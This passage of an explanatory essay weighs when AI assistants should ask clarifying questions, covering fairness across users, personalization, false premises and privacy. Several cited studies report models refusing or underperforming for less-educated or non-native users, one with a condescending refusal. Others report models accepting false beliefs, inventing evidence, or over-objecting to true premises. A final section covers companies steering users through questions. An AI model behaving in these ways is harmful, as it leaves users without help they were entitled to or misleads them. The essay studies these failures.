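The question raises the minority's score from 1 to 7.38 and lowers the majority's from 9 to 7.38. Majority users outnumber minority users nine to one, so the mean falls from 8.2 to 7.38, and an assistant that maximizes the mean won't ask. Averaged over all users, the value of the information is less than the burden of the question.

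Asking the question makes the groups equal, but not the individuals within them. The assistant serves about a tenth of users badly whether or not it asks. If it doesn't ask, nearly all of them are in the minority, whereas if it does, they are the people in either group whose one reply was untypical. Asking is fairer if the main objection is that the same people lose every time, but it is no improvement if the objection is that anyone gets an answer that bad.

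The result also depends on how much of a burden each question is. If each question subtracted 0.3 instead of 1, the mean would be highest with two questions, at 8.42. The majority would average 8.54 and the minority 7.38. In this example, two questions give a higher mean than none whenever each subtracts less than about 0.41, so making questions easier to answer removes much of the conflict between fairness and the average.

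Longer tasks favour asking too, because one reply then helps with more guesses. Without noise, a single question reveals the user's cluster and everyone gets *n* − 1, while guessing for a 90% majority gives an average of 0.9*n*, so asking is better on average only if there are more than ten preferences. With a lot of noise, a reply reveals little about the user's other tastes and asking is seldom worthwhile.

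### How much weight to give the worst-served users

A designer who cares about more than the mean can give extra weight to people who do badly. Park and colleagues use a standard measure from economics in which γ (gamma) is inequality aversion:

Welfare = average of utility^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

When γ is 0, this is the ordinary mean. As γ grows, low utilities count for more, and in the limit only the worst outcome matters.

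They tested the idea on 5,000 people's real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked. A program looked up a person's opinion of some kinds, starting with the most informative, and guessed the rest. Each lookup counted as a question and carried a penalty of 0.3. With no inequality aversion, the best number of questions was four, and asking fewer than three didn't raise the average at all. Four questions still left large inequalities, because the guesses favoured majority tastes. The best number rose to nine when inequality aversion (γ) was 5, and to all ten when it was 10.

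The test supports the basic claim that greater concern for people with unusual tastes can justify more questions. But nobody answered the questions, since the program took the replies from the rankings. An assistant that asks about all ten kinds of sushi is also no longer inferring any preferences, and real people might leave before answering every question.

In the mathematical model with two equal clusters and 10% noise, the best number of questions first rises with inequality aversion (γ) and then falls back to zero. When γ is extremely high, the only users who count are those for whom every guess is wrong. A question with a penalty of 1 can't help them, because the penalty cancels its benefit. It also leaves fewer guesses, which makes it more likely that all of them are wrong. The assistant does better to ask nothing and hedge, for example by planning a trip with half cheap activities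 and half expensive ones.

The sushi test gives a different result because its questions are less of a burden. Someone who answers all ten still ends up with a utility of 7, so even a designer who cares only about the worst-served person would ask them all. Whether asking is fairer therefore depends on how the burden of a question compares with the value of the reply.

### Who pays for the questions

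Park and colleagues acknowledge that their model assigns every user the same burden for answering a question, although the real burden varies. In the worked example, minority users are better off being asked unless the burden on them exceeds 7.38. Majority users who find questions hard to answer lose the most. They lose 0.62 because the assistant sometimes misreads them, plus whatever burden the question imposes. For example, a tenant in Ohio typing in a second language would have to answer a question about the country even though the assistant's guess was already right.

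People who write less fluent English also tend to get worse answers in the first place. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open-weight models. Each extra point on a four-point scale for one aspect of fluency went with an answer scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale, while using a model ten times as large added about 0.21. An automatic judge scored the answers, and its scores correlated only moderately with people's (0.55).

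This result supports both sides. Content, meaning how fully the request develops its ideas, was one of the aspects that mattered most, and a clarifying question can help the person develop them. But the person has to reply in the same English that caused the trouble. Zhou and colleagues tested only first answers, but they argue that needing extra turns to catch up is itself unfair to non-native speakers.

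Dialect causes similar problems. According to *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), Amazon's shopping chatbot Rufus gave more incorrect answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to prompts in standard American English. Typing errors widened the gap. A chatbot that misreads someone's request may also misread their reply to a clarifying question. Offering a few options to tap would avoid most of this, if one of them is right for the user.

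### What the assistant does with the reply

Asking makes answers fairer only if the assistant uses what it learns. In *LUCid*, stating the user's country fixed nearly all the location answers, but stating other facts helped less. When the four models were told that a user was a teenager, only 23% to 55% of their film or programme recommendations were suitable. The standard was strict, since one adult-rated film without a justification made the whole answer unsuitable. Malaviya and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4o, when given a user's age group or gender, adapted its answers better for some groups than for others.

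*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) tested how much extra facts about a user make advice safer. Professionals in health and finance invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, and described each with 14 facts such as income, debts and illnesses. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered general questions that any of these clients might ask, and another model rated the safety of the answers from 1 to 7. The answers scored about 5 when the rating model had no information about the client, but only about 3 when it had information showing that the client was highly vulnerable.

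The researchers then added one, three or five of the client's facts to the question. For highly vulnerable clients, the score rose from about 3 to nearly 4, still about a point lower than when the judge didn't know the client. It hardly changed for clients with low vulnerability. The researchers tried both the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists largely overlapped and worked about equally well, so choosing better facts probably wouldn't have closed the gap. No experts checked the safety ratings, and the researchers added the facts themselves, so a real exchange might go better or worse.

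Some information about a user can make a chatbot's answers worse. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions preceded by short user biographies. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models got fewer right when the biography described someone with little formal education or a non-native speaker of English. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions from users who had little formal education and were non-native speakers, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. In one refusal, it wrote that a question was outside the person's experience of life in a "small village", although it answered the same question correctly for other users.

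The models tested are old, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues accept that their invented biographies were caricatures and may have exaggerated the effect. But newer models can also lose accuracy when given irrelevant information about a person. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a user profile to questions about mathematics, common sense and general knowledge lowered accuracy by up to 4.3%. OpenAI's models were fairly resistant, more so than Google's Gemini models. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) found that chat history that helps a model answer personal questions can also cause mistakes on factual ones.

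Another test suggests that the harm depends on what the user discloses. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine models on difficult questions about philosophy and law. Accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points when the user stated an opinion, whether or not the model also had the user's personal information. In eight of the nine models, this information did not significantly change how often they agreed with a wrong opinion. This fits the earlier advice to ask about facts and goals before beliefs.

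None of the answers in these tests depended on who was asking. A person's schooling doesn't change the answer to a science question, so an assistant has no reason to ask about it. The risk comes from an assistant asking broader questions than necessary. Asking the tenant "Which country is the flat in?" establishes which law applies and reveals less about the person than "Where are you from?", which invites the tenant to mention a nationality.

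Research on simulated survey respondents also suggests that specific facts about a person are more useful than demographic labels. *Necessary for What?* (2026) reports that once models had seen eight of a person's answers, adding a demographic profile reduced the typical model's error in predicting that person's other answers by only 3% in one survey and 1% in another. An assistant that has asked a few relevant questions probably gains little from also knowing the user's age and education, although predicting opinions is different from giving advice.

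### Stating the default openly

Okite and colleagues object mainly to unstated defaults, because people who don't fit them get no sign that anything is wrong. They suggest that models acknowledge their uncertainty or give answers for several kinds of user. An assistant that recommends mobile carriers could begin with "I've assumed you're in the United States." This takes a second to read, and only people in other countries need to reply.

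With two more assumptions, the worked example can also compare this policy with asking. The first is that a minority user who sees the default can correct it with 2 units of effort, twice what answering a question takes, because the user has to notice the problem and explain it. The second is that the corrected answer fits as well as a majority user's does. The first two rows of the table repeat the earlier results, and the last two add these assumptions.

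| Policy | Majority average | Minority average | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without mentioning the default | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Ask one question | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |
| State the default, and every minority user corrects it | 9 | 7 | 8.8 |
| State the default, and half of them correct it | 9 | 4 | 8.5 |

Stating the default has the highest mean even if only half of the minority users respond. But it leaves all the correcting to the people the default failed. Minority users also do better when the assistant asks, especially if many of them don't speak up. Some users may be slow to tell a chatbot that its assumption was wrong, like the library readers who needed encouragement to ask for help.

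People also have to recognise when the default doesn't fit them. This is easy if the answer states which country it assumes, because people know where they live. But in one of Park and colleagues' examples, a visitor to an unfamiliar city doesn't know which type of traveller she is until the assistant asks whether she would prefer one place or another. Telling her that the answer assumes typical tastes wouldn't help her judge whether it suits her.

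A chatbot listing mobile carriers can usually just state which country it has assumed, since a wrong guess wastes only a minute. The tenant's letter is a better case for asking, because a wrong guess could lead to someone losing their home. A question like "What does a wedding look like?" may require neither stating an assumption nor asking, since a short answer can describe several traditions.

The test by Sadi and colleagues showed that models don't often choose to state their assumptions. Developers could instead have the assistant ask for the user's country once and save the reply, so one question would serve many conversations. The assistant would need to save the country as an explicit note, because models are poor at inferring such facts from old chats. When Okite and colleagues gave the four models a user's messages from 50 earlier conversations, 49% to 57% of the answers fitted the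 user, compared with 43% to 47% without any history and about 95% when the models were given the relevant fact in plain words. The researchers deliberately hid the clues in conversations about unrelated subjects, but a person's country is likely to come up in just such conversations.

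## Questioning a user's goals and beliefs

With a saved note of the tenant's country, the assistant would know which law applies, but not what the tenant wants from the letter or whether the tenant is right about the law. To address these points, it has to ask about the tenant's purpose or dispute something the tenant believes, and people may find either more intrusive than being asked where they live.

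### Facts, reasons and beliefs

A chatbot that asks a tenant "Which country is the flat in?" is seeking a missing fact. It accepts the request as it stands, and the tenant can answer without justifying anything. *InsufficiencyBench* uses 202 legal queries to test how models handle such gaps. A model has to notice that a potentially decisive fact is missing, identify it, and withhold a conclusion.

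The question "What do you hope the letter will achieve?" is about the tenant's reason for writing. Only the tenant can answer it, but they may not want to, or may not have decided what they want.

The tenant believes that withholding rent is lawful, but the assistant has to check this against the law rather than ask the tenant. If the tenant is wrong, the assistant should say so, quote the rule, and write a letter that demands the repair without threatening to withhold rent.

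*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) illustrates the difference with the question "Why did Justice Ginsburg dissent from the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision?" Ginsburg actually joined the majority. One sample reply gives a made-up reason for the dissent. Another declines to discuss the case without a citation. That sounds as careful as a clarifying question, but it still counts as a failure because the user needed a correction.

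The correction must also rest on the right law. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate advice about leases, gives less credit to a response that reaches the right conclusion using rules for the wrong kind of tenancy. If an assistant relied on a rule about shop leases to warn the tenant against withholding rent, the warning might be right by luck, but the assistant's advice on what to do instead could easily be wrong.

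Some beliefs in the request don't need checking. "My landlord won't fix the heating" may also be false, since the landlord may already have ordered a part. But the assistant can't look that up, and a polite letter asking for a repair date works either way. The belief about rent is worth checking because the assistant can investigate it and the tenant could lose their home if it's wrong. The law may also depend on another fact, such as whether the tenant has complained in writing, which the assistant would then need to ask about.

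### How models handle false premises

*Large Legal Fictions* (2024) warned that people without legal training might base their questions on "folk wisdom about the law", and found that models tended to accept false premises. Even some of the successes were doubtful, because Llama 2 often rejected a false claim about a judge's dissent by stating that the real case or judge didn't exist.

The problem can be hard to notice because the answers are good in other ways. In *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), three cancer physicians rated answers to 25 questions from patients and families. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 4.13 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for licensed social workers. But the physicians noticed that models often left mistaken beliefs uncorrected. In one example, someone's mother has advanced lymphoma, and her companions have told her that she will get no treatment. The person asks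 what to expect, and a model describes palliative care, although even advanced lymphoma is treatable and sometimes curable.

The researchers then built 585 questions around false beliefs about cancer, which physicians checked. GPT-5 fully corrected the belief in 42.1% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 41.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet in 40.0%. These rates probably understate how well the models would do with ordinary patients, because an older model had already failed on nearly all the questions. Prompting Gemini to be cautious raised its rate to at least 80%, but it then also wrongly identified false beliefs in a third to two-fifths of 150 questions that had none, up from 4%.

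The form of a request also affects whether a model challenges a false claim. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into five kinds of query, from neutral questions to demands for an article with evidence for the claim. Models that reasoned before answering failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims overall, and 37–70% when the user demanded an article. The researchers also read 240 failures by two open-weight models and found invented evidence in about 12%, almost always where the user had asked for something written. The tenant also wants a piece of writing, and a persuasive letter has to take the tenant's side.

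*Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) uses pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context, to explain why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. Listeners usually accommodate a speaker by going along with what the speaker takes for granted, but they also need some vigilance to notice reasons to doubt what they hear. A model with too little vigilance would write the tenant's letter without questioning the tenant's assumptions.

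Other results from 2026 show large differences between models. BullshitBench is a set of 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. In results reported by Arena, a site that compares AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly objected to 91% of the questions, GPT-5.4 to 48%, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37%, and the weakest models to only 2%. More reasoning didn't reliably help, and it made several model families worse. The scores call for some caution because Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the three judges, and a model that objected to every question would have scored 100%. In Anthropic's own tests on questions with false premises, Claude Mythos Preview scored 80.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.0%, according to hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations*.

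Objecting more often isn't necessarily an improvement. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compared methods for catching false premises on four sets of questions, and found that methods that caught more of them also tended to reject more true ones. In one test, Gemini 3 Flash judged individual premises about facts from Wikidata, a public database, and could search the web. It rejected 93.7% of the false premises but also 23.7% of the true ones.

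The practical effect of those error rates depends on how common false premises are. Wang and colleagues read 100 real chatbot questions and judged that about 13 contained one. If every question rested on a single premise, a checker with those error rates would catch 12 of the 13 false premises and wrongly dispute about 21 of the 87 true ones. When the researchers weighted their results by this 13% rate, answering directly did best, and having the model look for false premises first did worst. They accept that laypeople may hold more false beliefs about medicine and law. If 30 of 100 legal questions had a false premise, the same checker would correctly object to 28 questions and wrongly object to about 17. That could be worthwhile when a missed error might lead to an eviction, because a mistaken objection may take only a minute to read.

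The researchers trace the errors to fact-checking that rejects whatever it can't prove. An assistant should therefore distinguish "this is false" from "I couldn't confirm this". In the second case, it could tell the tenant that it found no rule allowing them to withhold rent and has left the threat out for now.

### Assumptions that neither side notices

The assistant can look up the law on rent, but not an assumption that nobody has noticed. *Ontologies in Design* (Haghighi, Landay and colleagues, 2025) shows this with requests for a picture of a tree. According to Stanford HAI's *When AI Imagines a Tree* (2025), Haghighi had pictured a tree with roots, but ChatGPT drew a lone trunk with branches. When she added that she was from Iran, it drew a tree with stereotypical Iranian patterns in a desert, still without roots. Roots appeared only when she began the request with "everything in the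 world is connected".

The researchers call such assumptions ontological, meaning they concern what exists and where one thing ends and another begins. The picture depends on whose surroundings it shows, such as those of someone in Iran or England. It also depends on what a tree is, including whether its roots and the fungi that connect it to other trees are part of it.

They also put 14 questions to each of four chatbots, including GPT-4 and Google's Bard. The chatbots acknowledged that people understand the world in different ways, but their definitions of a human all started from a biological individual. Bard described humans as interconnected beings only when told to consider non-Western philosophies. The chatbots tended to name Western schools of thought individually and to group others under labels such as "African ontologies".

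The researchers make clear that this evidence is illustrative. They asked each chatbot each question only once, the chatbots are now old, and a sentence about everything being connected comes close to a request for roots. A tree without roots also does little harm. Their therapy example is more serious, because a chatbot that treats healing as an individual matter may never mention healing as part of a community.

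Clarifying questions are a poor way to uncover assumptions that the user and the assistant share. An assistant can ask "Should I show the roots?" only if it already treats roots as a possible part of the picture. "What kind of tree would you like?" would probably get the reply "an oak", which leaves out the roots. A user who imagines the same rootless tree has no reason to object, and Haghighi and colleagues point out that people may not notice a model's limitations when its views match their own. The tenant's request may make a similar assumption, that the dispute is between one tenant and one landlord. If a single boiler heats the whole building, the neighbours are cold too, and a joint letter might work better.

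Haghighi and colleagues doubt that telling a model to criticise its own answers would solve the problem, because the chatbots mostly described other worldviews in generalities. They suggest that designers look for "breakdowns", moments when something familiar stops working as expected and people notice what they had taken for granted. The missing roots were a breakdown for Haghighi. The researchers want such moments to be an ordinary part of using a system, so that other views don't seem exotic. They also offer four things for designers to examine:

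- **Pluralism:** whether the system leaves room for more than one way of understanding the world.
- **Groundedness:** whether it ties a view to a particular place and people, or reduces it to a label.
- **Liveliness:** whether it allows for views that change.
- **Enactment:** whether it acts on the views it describes. A chatbot that mentions interconnected humans and then ignores them in its other answers falls short here.

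These are design directions, and the researchers didn't test whether they help users. A simple version would be an image generator that returns several images of a tree, including one that shows its roots and neighbouring trees. The user would then see that there was a choice without having to answer a question.

### The case for probing and the case against

The case for asking about goals and challenging beliefs rests on the possibility that an answer can do exactly what the request says and still defeat its purpose:

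1. People ask for whatever they think will get them what they want.
2. Some of them are mistaken, either about the facts or about what would work.
3. Granting the request then leaves them no better off, and sometimes worse off.
4. A question or a correction can reveal the mistake before they act on it.

The tenant's letter could fit all four premises. The fourth is the weakest, since it requires the assistant to recognise the mistake or ask a question that exposes it. The case against probing doesn't deny any of this, but holds that some help isn't the assistant's to give:

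1. Adults may choose their own aims and take their own risks.
2. They don't owe anyone a reason for a request.
3. Their reasons are personal data, which a company may keep.
4. Whoever chooses the questions has some power over what people decide.

### Paternalism and the right not to explain

Warning the tenant that withholding rent is unlawful isn't paternalistic, because it doesn't try to change the tenant's goal. The assistant becomes paternalistic if it decides the tenant ought to stay on good terms with the landlord, or if it refuses to write anything until the tenant agrees. The best safeguard is to let the tenant decide. If the tenant understands the risk after one clear warning and still wants the threat in the letter, the assistant can include it.

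The objection is stronger against an assistant that keeps questioning a settled point. Larson, in *Premises, Problems, and the Conversational Blind Spot of Language Models*, complains that models often do this. For example, a user who has received a diagnosis asks what follows from it, and the model asks whether there really was a diagnosis. Larson offers this as an opinion and doesn't measure how often it happens, but the high rate of mistaken objections in the tests of false premises makes it believable. Some people also adopt a false premise on purpose. A novelist writing about a rent strike may want the letter exactly as requested, including the legal mistake. Mentioning the law once would do no harm, but repeating the point would be a nuisance.

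The right not to give a reason protects people who have good grounds for silence. Someone who asks how to end a joint tenancy may be planning to leave a violent partner, and may be typing on a shared device. "Why do you want to know?" can also sound like a test the person has to pass. An optional question helps, but it is optional only if people who ignore it still get a useful answer.

The assistant can often avoid asking about a user's purpose by covering the likely purposes in its answer. It could write the demand for repairs and add, "If you'd rather leave, don't send this yet, because you may be able to negotiate an end to the lease." The tenant can then choose without revealing anything. This works when there are a few common purposes. It wouldn't have helped the library reader who asked about a place and needed information on rat repellents, because nobody would have thought to include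 rats. If the librarian respects that reader's silence, some needs stay hidden, but a reader who has heard why the librarian is asking can decide whether to accept that.

### Personal data

Many people tell chatbots a lot about themselves. Thousands of Fitbit users described their symptoms to the chatbots in the *SymptomAI* study, though most who enrolled didn't finish. But few people answered the Wayfinding AI questions that appeared inside long replies. People also disclose things unprompted, such as the health facts that *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* drew from earlier chats.

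This suggests that people answer more readily when they can see the questions and expect something useful in return. But the Fitbit users had volunteered for a health study, so they may have been unusually willing to discuss their health. A tenant might be warier of questions about money or immigration status. These studies also don't show whether people reveal more or less when a chatbot explains why it is asking.

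An explanation gives the user a way to judge the question. If the assistant tells a tenant "I'm asking because the rules on withholding rent differ between countries", the tenant can see that they need to give only their country, not their address. A narrow question can even reduce the data a company receives, because a tenant who doesn't know what matters may paste in the whole lease, with names and bank details.

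This reply doesn't cover what happens to the data afterwards. Saving the tenant's country to avoid asking again carries little risk, but a saved note that the tenant is behind on the rent could do real damage if it reached the landlord. The assistant could use such facts for the current letter and save them only if the tenant agrees. The tenant would still have to trust the company to honour that, because no wording of the question can guarantee it.

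### Steering through questions

A question can influence a decision even when the assistant asks it in good faith. Asking a tenant "Do you want to stay or leave?" leaves out the option of staying at a lower rent until the heating works. Haghighi and colleagues make a similar point about preference training, in which raters can choose only among the replies they are shown. A company could also steer people deliberately. If it earned a fee for referrals to lawyers, it would have a reason to ask, "Are you worried about ending up in court?"

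The usual reply is that a direct answer also steers people, and a question at least makes the choice visible. That is a fair response to anyone who thinks the transactional model is neutral, but it is less reassuring about questions themselves, because people who have picked an option may regard the result as their own decision. In the experiment with planted faults, people were more likely to miss a fault in the parts of an answer that the assistant had asked them about, which gives some reason for concern.

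Designers can reduce the influence without removing it. The assistant can add "or something else" to a list of options, vary their order, and explain how each reply would change the letter. It can also ask an open question first, such as "What would you like to happen?", and offer options only if the tenant is stuck. An open question steers the tenant less, but it takes more effort to answer and may lead them to reveal more personal information. These measures are less effective against deliberate steering, because the company that profits from a question also writes the explanation for it. Someone outside the company would have to compare the questions its assistant asks with the products it sells.
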